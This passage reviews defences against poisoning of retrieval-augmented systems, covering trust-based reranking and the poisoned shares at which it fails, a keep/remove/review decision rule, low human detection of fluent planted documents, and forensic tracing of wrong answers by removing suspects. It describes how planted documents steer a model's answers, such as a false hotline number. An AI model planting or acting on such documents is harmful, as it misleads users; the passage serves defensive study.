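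**Lowering a document's weight** has the same effect as removing it if the system then drops it from the few documents that the answering model reads. Mohanty and colleagues reranked documents by a trust score based partly on how well the documents agreed with one another. They expected clean documents to rank higher as long as fewer than half of the set was poisoned. On Natural Questions, however, the poisoned documents moved ahead once they made up 21% of the set. In two other collections, this happened at 25% and 56%.

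The full system reduced attack success on Natural Questions from 79% to 1% when an earlier filter could recognise the copied question in the planted documents. When the documents didn't contain the question, the reranking and later discards slightly increased attack success, from 56% with no defence to 62%.

**Human review** makes a false alarm less harmful, because the document stays available if the reviewer approves it. Kumar and Sahaym describe a rule, credited to Chow, in which the system can keep a document, remove it or refer it for review. Suppose the loss from a review is a tenth of the loss from a wrong removal, c is 20, and reviewers are always right. Review then has the lowest expected loss when the probability of poisoning is between 0.5% and 90%. In the example of 1,000 questions, this would justify reviewing the documents flagged by the yes-or-no filter (0.9% poisoned), but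 not the top suspect from every set (0.09% poisoned).

Human reviewers in *SilentRetrieval* flagged only 14.7% of fluent poisoned documents. They would probably do better if they checked the documents' claims, for instance by looking up the hotline number. Kumar and Sahaym only simulated human review, using the true labels, and there seems to be no published test of a review queue ordered by a model's suspicion ranking. Such a queue would need scores that are comparable across questions, because separate rankings for 1,000 questions would put 1,000 documents in first place without showing which to review first.

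**Tracing a known wrong answer** is the most promising use, because the base rate of poisoning is much higher than in routine use. Suppose poisoning causes half of the wrong answers that users report, and the judge still ranks the poisoned document first 90% of the time. The top-ranked document then has a 45% chance of being poisoned, compared with 0.09% in routine use. The judge can also look for documents that support the wrong answer, as RAGForensics does. When Chen, Chen and colleagues rebuilt that system with three small models, it detected poisoning on 85% to 99% of the affected questions and took 5 to 17 seconds per question.

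An investigator can then test a suspect by removing it temporarily and asking the question again. A single removal may change nothing if several documents support the same false answer. Dahal and Xiong found that, with five planted documents per question on Natural Questions, at least one was enough by itself to reproduce the planted answer in 91 of 92 successful attacks. The investigator therefore has to keep removing suspects in ranked order, without restoring any, until the wrong answer disappears. Restoring each one separately then shows which documents can cause the error.
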